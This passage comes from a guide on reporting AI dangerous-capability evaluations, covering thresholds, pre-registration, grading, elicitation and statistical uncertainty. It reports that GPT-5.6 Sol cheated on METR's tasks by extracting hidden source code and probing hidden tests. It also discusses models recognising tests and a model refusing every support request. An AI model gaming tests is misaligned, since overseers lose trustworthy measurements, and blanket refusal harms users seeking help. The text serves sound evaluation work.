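Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability. Suppose also that a model with the capability would score below 60% only 2% of the time, while a model without it would do so half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model has the capability after each result:

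- After a score below 60%: (0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4%.
- After a score of 60% or more: (0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 66%.

The low score nearly rules out the capability, but the high score only raises the reader's confidence that the model has it from 50% to 66%. A rule-in threshold instead needs a test so difficult and realistic that a model without the capability would almost never pass.

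The argument for ruling out a capability depends heavily on that 2% figure being right. If the model refused some of the questions, or the evaluators gave it a poor prompt or a broken tool, a capable model could easily score below 60%. Developers who rely on low scores therefore need to show that they tried hard to get high ones.

Irrelevant questions can also cause a test to miss a capability. The fictional developer admits that about 30% of its questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most weapon-makers probably wouldn't use. Suppose a model gets 72% of the relevant questions right and guesses on the others, which have four options each. Its overall score is 0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 58%, so the developer would rule out the capability despite the model's high score on the relevant questions. Reporting that score separately would reveal the problem.

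The report also has to specify which score is compared with the threshold. In another of the sample answers, a fictional model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. If the threshold is 60%, only the first figure would rule out the capability. The higher figure is usually the safer choice, because attackers can also add tools and try again. But it may overstate the danger a little, because an attacker with five answers won't always know which is best.

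Easy tests are becoming less useful for this purpose as models improve. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the human experts' average on the virology questions described earlier, so a developer could not use that test to rule out much about what the model can do. Developers of such models have to run harder studies, or assume that the capability is present and base their case for safety on their safeguards.

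### Setting the threshold before seeing the score

Suppose the model scores 65%, and the developer then decides that 70% would have been a more sensible threshold and reports that the model "scored below the rule-out threshold". If the developer would have moved the threshold above any score, the report would contain that sentence whether or not the model was dangerous. The sentence is therefore not evidence either way, and a reader who started at 50% should stay there.

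The score is still informative, because a reader who knows that the model scored 65% and undergraduates scored 60% can ignore the new threshold and judge the result directly. This is a good reason to publish raw scores and baselines alongside any verdict.

Pre-registration makes it harder for a developer to change the threshold unnoticed. Before testing starts, the developer publishes its thresholds and planned interpretation or files a dated copy with a third party. A useful registration would name the version of the test, the conditions, the score that counts, and the action that follows from each result. If publishing the thresholds would reveal something sensitive, a government institute can hold them instead.

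A developer that registered nothing in advance can still state falsification conditions, which are the results that would have changed its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give partial credit for stating these conditions and full credit if the report also says whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance. A developer that settled on its interpretation later can still get full credit, but it has to disclose that it did not register the interpretation in advance.

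Their sample answer describes a developer that sent its conditions to the UK and US institutes before testing. It would have raised the model's risk level if at least three of these five things had happened:

- The model beat the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- Novices did at least 30 percentage points better with the model.
- Red-teamers got past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
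- Internal testers found a "major" increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thought the model needed stronger safeguards.

These conditions are much clearer than a general statement that the company weighed the evidence. But the rule counts all five equally, which is a weakness. The model could double novices' success rate, from 40% to 80%, and still keep its lower risk level if only one other condition was met. Another sample answer calls the uplift study the developer's primary evidence, so it seems odd to let less direct evidence override it. The last two conditions also depend on people's judgement, which the developer can influence by choosing the testers and panel members. Because this developer registered its rule, outsiders could raise these objections before they knew the results.

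Developers sometimes have good reasons to depart from the plan. They may find a mistake in the answer key, or red-teamers may discover a danger nobody had thought to include. McCaslin and colleagues allow changes of interpretation if the report acknowledges them. The clearest way to do that is to give the result under the original rule, then the revised result and the reason for the change.

### Does the score measure the right thing?

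Registering a test does not fix it if it measures the wrong thing. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures, is a major theme of Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026). The post is mostly about how models behave, whereas the troubleshooting test concerns what a model can do. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. It writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a particular set of tests.

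Refusal rates are easy to count, but they can be a misleading measure of safety. Refusing is usually the right response to a request for weapon instructions. But Anthropic warns against relying on refusal rates in conversations about suicide and self-harm, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score but would not support anyone or direct them to human help.

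Suppose a test has 100 such conversations, in which 20 users ask for methods and 80 ask for support. One model refuses all 100, while another withholds the methods from the 20 and helps the other 80. The first has a refusal rate of 100% and the second a rate of 20%, so a developer that equated refusal with safety would choose the first model, even though it refused 80 users who asked for support.

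Anthropic also gives the example of a user asking for the right dose of a drug. The user means no harm, but a wrong answer could be dangerous, and a refusal rate doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. According to Ryan, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests in biology and cybersecurity while withholding operational details that could enable harm. It recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

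Two rates are much better than one, but neither measures how good the help was. Someone has to judge the answers, and the report has to explain what counted as a good one. Anthropic advises developers to have subject experts decide what an appropriate response looks like, and measurement specialists decide how to sample and score the responses.

The length of the test conversations can also limit the claim. Anthropic warns that people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A test with one message per conversation supports a claim only about first replies. To claim that its model is safe to talk to for an hour, a developer needs to test long conversations and look at when the model fails as well as how often.

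Evaluators can check for some of these problems by imagining a useless model that would score well on their test. For a refusal rate, this is a model that refuses everything. For a multiple-choice test, it might be one that tends to pick the longest answer. If such a model could score well, the report should explain how the evaluators ruled that out. Anthropic notes that results can change when evaluators rearrange the answer options or switch to open-ended questions, which suggests that some scores partly measure how a model responds to the format.

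Readers can do a rough check themselves if they see some of the test. McCaslin and colleagues require at least one question with a sample answer. Full credit depends on stating whether the question is typical, because an unusually hard one would make the whole test look more demanding than it is. Their example blanks out the pathogen and the method but keeps the structure of the task, and places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

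Even a well-designed test only approximates real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls evaluations proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. It treats as central the question of how well results carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is harder to answer when models recognise that they are being tested. The report should therefore describe the situations its claim covers and avoid claims about how the model behaves in general.

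### Writing the limitations

"Benchmarks may not reflect real-world performance" is true of every benchmark, so it doesn't help readers judge a particular result. A useful statement of a limitation specifies the claim it affects and the direction of the likely error. For example, a report might say, "Participants had two days. Novices with several months to learn might gain more from the model, so our result may understate the risk."

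People who had run uplift studies in biology and chemistry described several limitations of this kind in interviews with McCaslin and colleagues. The studies are short, and participants often have to make a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent, which may be easier or harder than making the real one. Researchers also have to choose between studying one step in depth, which can't show that novices would complete the others, and studying a whole route to a weapon, which may not reveal where the model helped.

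A report should state its most serious limitations next to the conclusion, where a reader in a hurry will see them. If a limitation could reverse the conclusion, the developer should weaken the conclusion. For example, a report shouldn't call a risk "very low" on page 3 and then explain on page 90 that the main test may have missed it.

### Reporting disagreement

A report usually gives one conclusion, even if the people who ran the tests disagreed about it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain how they dealt with any notable disagreement. If there was none, developers must say so and, for full credit, outline how they would have handled it.

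In a sample answer, three of the eight people on a safety team object to a "medium risk" rating. One finds the observations from an uplift study more worrying than the numbers, another thinks the red team needed four to six more weeks, and the third expects the model to improve faster than the report assumes. Two of the three outside experts who review the dispute support the rating. The company keeps it but schedules an earlier retest and more monitoring.

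Readers learn much more from that account than from "medium risk" alone, because the vote shows that the conclusion was contested and the objections show where the evidence is weakest. Few companies are likely to disclose this much voluntarily, and on a small team colleagues could often guess who had objected. A developer can protect its staff by describing the arguments without names or job titles, and by giving the number of objectors only when the team is large enough to keep them anonymous.

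The same section should address serious disagreement from outside. thezvi disputes Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 did not cross one of the company's thresholds for automated research. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. The estimate is for a different internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close in capability. A developer that knows of such an estimate should cite it and explain why it reached a different conclusion.

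### Stating the time for interpretation

Readers can't tell from a statement like "Our safety team reviewed the results before launch" whether the review took three weeks or an afternoon. In the sample answer from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer finishes testing by 23 December, the team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January and makes a recommendation, and the public release follows on 25 January. Readers can see from these dates that the team had two weeks to discuss the results and the company's leaders had another ten days to act on its advice.

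Those dates don't show whether the advice could have changed anything. If the company had announced the launch date in November, the team would have been under pressure to find that the model was ready. Developers could easily also report when they set the launch date and whether the safety team had the power to delay it.

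## Describing the test, the model and the conditions

Before readers compare a score with a threshold, they need to know how the evaluators got the score. The same model can do well or badly on the same questions depending on the answer format, the tools it can use and how many attempts count. The table lists what a report should state. McCaslin and colleagues ask for all but two of these items. The International Network adds one, the company that served the model. The other, in the last row, follows from the Network's advice to check for cheating.

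| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Number of questions, and how evaluators picked them from a longer test | An easy or narrow selection passes for the whole test |
| Answer format and scoring rule | Readers compare scores from what are really different tests |
| Who wrote the answer key and who checked it | Mistakes in the key look like mistakes by the model |
| Human graders' number, expertise and agreement, and whether they knew whose answers they were marking | One lenient grader raises the score |
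| The autograder's model, instructions and agreement with people | A bias in marking shifts every score |
| Exact model version, and how it differs from the released one | The results describe a weaker model than the one people can use |
| Company that served the model | A faulty or cut-down copy gets a low score |
| Safeguards on or off, and any attempts to get past them | Refusal looks like inability |
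| Prompts, tools and scaffolding, and how evaluators developed them | Poor prompting looks like inability |
| Attempts per question, and how they combine into a score | One success in twelve looks like reliable success |
| Limits on text, reasoning and time | The model runs out of budget, and readers think it can't do the task |
| Treatment of cheating and broken runs | The result depends on a rule that readers never see |

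### Questions and answer keys

When evaluators use only part of a test, which questions they choose can matter more than how many. McCaslin and colleagues point out that choosing unusually hard questions can set too high a standard, while a broad test can improve if evaluators keep only the questions about the skill relevant to the threat.

Suppose a test has 200 text questions and 100 image questions, and the evaluators drop the image questions because their software can't display them. A model that gets 60% of the text questions right and would have got 30% of the image questions right scores 60% instead of 50%. The expert average from the full test is then the wrong baseline, and readers can spot this only if the report says how many questions the full test has, how many were used, and why the rest were dropped.

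Mistakes in the answer key limit how high a model can score. If one answer in ten is wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and scores will level off near there even as models improve. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which scores on several biology benchmarks plateaued well below 100%, probably in part because of such errors. A key can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a correct answer given in different units.

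In one sample answer, two microbiologists with doctorates write the marking guide, two others check it, and the team drops five questions on which the experts disagree. Dropping disputed questions is sensible, but the report should state how many were dropped, because experts may disagree most about the hardest ones.

### The same virology test in two formats

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, published in April 2025, includes results on 350 questions from an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. To answer them, a model must work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI used a single-select format, in which the model picks one answer from a list. o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1.

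SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify all the correct choices. SecureBio later tested both models this way and found a clear difference (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct choice, tested by OpenAI | 59% | 59% | None |
| All correct choices, tested by SecureBio | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

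In the easier format, a model only has to find one right answer. Suppose a question offers five explanations, A to E, for a failed experiment, and only B is right. A model that can recognise B but can't judge the other four gets the point, and so does a model that can judge all five. If B and D are both right and the model must find both, the first model misses D and gets nothing, while the second still gets the point.

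Giving a point only when every judgement in a question is right can widen the gap between models' scores. Suppose each question has five statements and the model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly will get 0.81⁵, or about 35%, of the questions right, while one that judges 85% correctly will get about 44%. Under these assumptions, a four-point improvement on individual statements is enough to produce the nine-point difference between o1 and o3.

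That explains why the harder format separated the two models, but one might still have expected o3 to score slightly higher in the easier one. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models. This could happen at only 59% if many of the remaining questions had wrong answers in the key or depended on image details that neither model could interpret.

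Reed and colleagues are right to offer this only as a possibility. The two sets of questions differed slightly, a different organisation ran the second test, and with 350 questions, chance alone could hide a gap of several points.

OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might explain the tie. It was more helpful about ProtocolQA. It turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, and had 19 scientists with doctorates take the new version.

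Human scores also depend on the test's format. OpenAI gives a human average of 40% on its virology test, whereas Anthropic uses an expert average of 22.1%. The different baselines suggest that the two companies were not running the same test. A reader who compared o3's 59% with the lower baseline would greatly overestimate the model's lead over people, and one who compared it with the 0.58 that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 in 2026 would think that models had made no progress in over a year.

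This kind of mismatch is hard to avoid completely. To compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts, Reed and colleagues put its score in the easier format beside human scores from the harder one, and disclosed the difference under the chart.

The 2025 scores are now useful only as an illustration. A pre-release model that SecureBio assessed in 2026 scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other model SecureBio had tested.

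### Human graders

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but someone has to judge a written protocol or plan. In a sample answer from McCaslin and colleagues, three experts mark each response without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Their scores differ on 23% of the questions. They discuss each of these for 15 minutes, then either agree on a score or exclude the response. They exclude 7% of responses.

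Readers need to know how well the graders agreed before those discussions, because afterwards they agree on everything that remains. The usual statistics are Cohen's kappa, for two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Another of the sample answers reports an alpha of 0.81, with the most agreement on factual recall and the least on the risks of a procedure. This breakdown is useful because a dangerous capability evaluation may depend heavily on the questions that graders find hardest to mark.

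### Checking an autograder against people

Autograders are much cheaper than experts, so evaluators can use them to mark thousands of answers. To check an autograder, evaluators ask experts to mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the autograder's marks. At least two experts should mark each sampled answer, because evaluators can't expect an autograder to agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If the report compares two models, the sample should include answers from both, since the autograder may mark one model's answers more leniently.

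Suppose a model has given 2,000 answers and the experts mark 200 of them, with these invented results:

| | Autograder: correct | Autograder: wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts: correct | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Experts: wrong | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The autograder agrees with the experts on 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%, but a program that marked every answer wrong would agree with them on 70%. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The experts mark 30% of answers correct and the autograder marks 40% correct, so the expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which is only moderate agreement.

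The autograder accepts 30 answers that the experts reject, but rejects only 10 that they accept, so the model scores 40% with the autograder and 30% with the experts. If the threshold is 35%, the model is above it with the autograder and below it with the experts.

Evaluators can use the sample to correct the full score. If the autograder gives the model 42% on all 2,000 answers but marks 10 points too high on the sample, a better estimate is 32%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the International Network suggests for making automated grading more reliable.

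A single agreement statistic can hide an autograder's tendency to mark too high or too low. McCaslin and colleagues accept a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers. An autograder that gave every answer two marks more than the experts did would have a perfect Spearman correlation with them, so a report that uses this statistic should also give the average difference in marks.

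OpenAI used an earlier model, o1-preview, to mark o3's long answers about biological threats. It checked the marks with one biosecurity expert and used the expert's feedback to adjust the autograder and the marking guide. This is better than no check, but one expert can't show how much experts disagree. A fair check also needs answers that weren't used to make the adjustments. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which autograders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably, so a second autograder from another company would be worth trying.

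### Which model, and with which safeguards

Developers often test a model while still training it, so a report may mix results from several versions. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer that lists a date and time for each version and notes which one the company released. If the company ran a test only on an earlier version, they want an estimate of how much more capable the released model is, although a short description in words is enough.

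Outside testers can be equally specific. SecureBio states that it tested the more recent of two pre-release versions, with reasoning effort set to "xhigh".

The same version of a model may perform differently depending on which company runs it. Some providers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or limit how much text it can handle at once. The International Network advises evaluators to compare their first results with published scores and investigate any large gap, which may be caused by a fault in the setup.

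Safeguards can change a result completely, so readers need results both with and without them. On OpenAI's long biology questions, the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every category, while the versions intended for launch consistently refused to help with operational planning. The helpful-only scores indicate what someone might get from the model after a successful jailbreak, and the refusals indicate what happens without one.

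A model with safeguards can outperform its helpful-only version. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed the model's refusals also damaged its performance. The safest approach is therefore to test both versions and base any rule-out claim on the higher score.

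### Prompts, tools, attempts and budget

Web access raised o3's score by 7% on a test of obscure laboratory know-how but made no difference to o4-mini's. OpenAI left results obtained with browsing out of its chart for public hacking challenges because the model could have looked up the answers.

A report should describe any hints given to the model with the same care. In an exercise on a simulated company network, o3 could not complete the attack unaided or when given a rough plan, but it succeeded fairly often when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. The claim that o3 "completed the attack" would therefore be true in only one of the three conditions.

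The rule for counting attempts can vary even among one company's tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing, lists three rules for a single developer:

- Pass@12 for hacking challenges, where the model succeeds if at least one of 12 attempts works.
- Often pass@1 for self-improvement tests, which is the success rate on a single attempt.
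- Consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions, where the most common of 32 answers counts.

Different rules for scoring repeated attempts can give very different scores for the same ability. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. On a multiple-choice question that it gets right 10% of the time, its consensus score will usually be zero, because some wrong answer will be more common. Pass@12 suits hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. Consensus is better when the user can't check the answers. The report should state the rule next to each score and explain why it suits the threat.

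Limits on computing can also lower a model's score. In the sample answers, the fictional developer lets its model write up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) per response and work for 120 seconds, compared with 30 seconds in the public version. A limit is easier to interpret alongside the number of failed attempts that ended because the model reached it. If most of them did, the score partly reflects the limit.

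OpenAI writes that it tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", so readers can't tell which tests got which treatment. Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that none gave full details of elicitation. The Future of Life Institute found that two developers had tested helpful-only versions but had not mentioned any extra training for the particular tests. A developer that skipped this training should say so, because a determined attacker with access to the weights might do it.

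Some prompts and techniques may be too useful to attackers or competitors to publish, but a developer can nearly always say how much effort it put into elicitation, and readers can learn a lot from that. For example, McCaslin and colleagues' fictional company had six full-time researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks, and spent another 12 hours on one test because the model kept refusing.

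### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when a report contains all of these details, its result sometimes depends on one scoring decision, as it did when METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

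METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It adjusts the agent's setup on a small group of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate group. Finally, it fits a curve to the successes and failures. A typical curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

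When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

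METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest tasks are few, but they have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%. If enough cheating runs on those tasks count as successes, the curve stays above 50% until well past the length of the longest task. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, extrapolates far beyond anything the model attempted. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

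Each rule rests on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task without cheating, though it might have. Counting it as success gives the model credit for ordinary software work, when it instead showed an ability to find flaws in the test. Discarding the runs isn't neutral either, because it left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

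All three values belong in the report because each one alone would mislead someone. A reader who saw only the 11.3 hours would place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer does when describing the standard result. That is a reasonable way to compare models under one rule, but 11.3 hours is the lowest of the three estimates, so it is a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous capability. A reader who saw only the 270 hours might think the model could do weeks of skilled work unaided.

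METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was right to state this basis, because readers might otherwise assume the conclusion rested on the time horizon.

The report should also include the exact instructions given to the model, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Readers would benefit from a count of cheating runs by task length and from knowing who decided which runs counted as cheating. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs.

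Even without any cheating, measuring the human times involves judgement. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that different conventions for these times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Top engineers would finish sooner than the professionals METR hired, so using their times would make the tasks count as shorter. METR also leaves out people who tried and failed, and including them would make the tasks count as longer.

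### What an outsider can rerun

Who can repeat a test depends on who has the model and who has the questions.

| | Public questions | Private questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights that anyone can download | Anyone with enough computing power | Whoever holds the questions |
| Model available only through a company's service | Anyone, for as long as the company offers that version | Whoever holds the questions |
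| Unreleased or helpful-only version | The developer and any testers it allows in | The same people, if they also have the questions |

Models with downloadable weights are the easiest to check. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with about 501 billion parameters. Rerunning a test on it takes powerful hardware, but the developer can't withdraw or quietly change a copy that someone else already has. An outsider would still need the prompts and settings, as well as the numerical precision, because Reflection AI designed Beam to run in compressed formats too.

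The virology case falls in the middle row of the table. Few outsiders could have repeated OpenAI's test, because the questions were private. SecureBio had the questions, so it could test o1 and o3 in the harder format and find the difference that OpenAI's result did not show.

Outsiders can sometimes redo the analysis when they can't rerun the test. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code but keeps some of its tasks private. In *How to game the METR plot*, one critic used the published results to question an early estimate of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon. The model had succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people between one and two hours, so its horizon should arguably have been longer. But it had failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The critic also objected that people were drawing large conclusions from 14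 samples.

Nobody could have found this from the 59-minute figure alone. Evaluators who can't share their questions should therefore consider publishing the result of each attempt, with a code number and a difficulty level for each question. Readers can then recalculate averages, try a different curve and see whether the result depends on a few questions. Without the transcripts, they can't check whether the grader marked an answer fairly or whether a run METR labelled as cheating really was cheating.

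A trusted body can also keep the test questions private and run other people's models on them. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that does this in a secure environment, using data that developers haven't seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it won't yet help anyone check a result about biological weapons or hacking.

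## Reporting scores with uncertainty and comparisons

Someone who reruns a test with the same model and settings will probably get a slightly different score, because models often answer the same question differently on different runs. Another set of equally good questions might also raise or lower the score. Readers therefore need a range around each score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, Miller (2024) complains that AI developers usually print the highest result in bold without checking whether its lead could be due to chance.

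### The range around one score

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically move if the evaluators drew a new set of similar questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, where p is the score and n is the number of questions, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which gives 75.6% to 90.4%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true score. Miller recommends this method for large tests and suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

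On small tests these intervals are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which consists of every true score p that is compatible with the result. A value of p is compatible if the observed 83% is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself would produce:

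|0.83 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 100)

The two values of p that just satisfy this are 0.7445 and 0.8911, so the 95% interval is about 74% to 89%. It extends further below 83% than above it, because scores can't exceed 100%.

The two methods nearly agree for a score of 83 out of 100, but they diverge for very high or low scores. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the simple interval is 85% to 105%, which includes impossible scores above 100%, while the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%.

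The interval can also change the conclusion. The fictional troubleshooting model scored 52%, below its rule-out threshold of 60%, but if the test had only 100 questions, the interval would extend to about 61.5%. A cautious developer would compare the top of the interval with the threshold.

### Comparing 83 with 87

Suppose a second model scores 87 on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference combines the two models' standard errors:

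SE = √(0.038² + 0.034²) ≈ 0.050

The difference is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +14. The second model could be much better or somewhat worse than the first, so a report shouldn't claim an improvement.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. To detect a true difference of 4 points with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about this many questions for each model:

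n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,250

With only 100 questions each, the power is about 12%, so the evaluators would miss a real improvement of this size nearly nine times out of ten. A result of "no significant difference between the models" would therefore be weak evidence that they perform equally well. This matters for safety because developers often argue that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, and a small test will usually appear to support that argument even if it is false.

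### Using the same questions for both models

Evaluators can do much better if both models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a paired analysis removes that shared difficulty by looking at the difference on each question. These invented results give the same scores of 83 and 87:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
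| First model right | 80 | 3 | 83 |
| First model wrong | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The 90 questions on which the models did equally well don't affect the difference. Its standard error depends on the ten where they differed:

SE = √((0.10 − 0.04²) ÷ 100) ≈ 0.031

The interval shrinks to about −2 to +10 points. It still includes zero because a seven-to-three split is no more surprising than seven heads in ten coin tosses. But evaluators now need only about 480 questions to detect a 4-point difference with 80% power, as long as the models still disagree on about a tenth of them.

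Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends that reports include the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. In his fictional example, a model's 2.5-point lead on a test of 5,000 maths questions is statistically significant, but its 3.1-point deficit on 164 coding questions is not.

Readers can't do a paired analysis from the two overall scores alone, which is another reason to publish the result for each question. If the developer can't do that, it can at least publish the four numbers in the middle of a table like the one above.

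Few safety tests are large enough to detect small changes. If two models disagreed on a tenth of the questions in OpenAI's 108-question version of ProtocolQA, the true difference between them would have to be at least about 8 points for a paired analysis to detect it 80% of the time. A report that claims "no meaningful increase" should state this minimum detectable difference so that readers can decide whether a smaller increase would worry them.

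### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a model never gives harmful instructions in 300 independent trials. The simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluators had proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives:

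p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no failures in 300 trials. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. That limit is about 10% for 30 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000.

The 1% figure is a one-sided 95% limit. The exact two-sided interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues test, has an upper limit of 1.2%, so the report should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

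A low limit may not be very reassuring for a widely used model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time, and would then fail about 5,000 times in a million similar conversations. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker looks for the model's weak points instead of sending a random sample of requests, so developers shouldn't present "below 1%" as the chance that an attack will succeed.

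### When questions are related

These formulas assume that each question provides separate evidence. Many tests violate that assumption because they include several questions about one experiment, or several rewordings of the same harmful request. If a model misinterprets the experiment, it may get every question about it wrong.

Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 100 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the test carries about as much information as 33 independent questions. The interval around a score of 83% widens from 74–89% to about 67–92%. Similarly, 300 trials without a failure might be 60 requests, each worded five ways. At the same correlation, they would count as about 100 independent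 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 3%.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, which means the test provided only about a ninth as much information as its number of questions suggested.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 school maths problems from a benchmark that generates variants of each problem from a template. A small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between selections when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

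Coding tasks were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Readers therefore need the number of sources and some estimate of the correlation, as well as the number of questions.

Evaluators can usually estimate the effect of grouping from their own results, but they need enough groups. When all 40 coding tasks came from one project, intervals that Qiu made by resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark and widening the interval to match worked better. This method worked less well for pass@16 scores, so developers who use pass@12 for hacking tests should be careful about using it.

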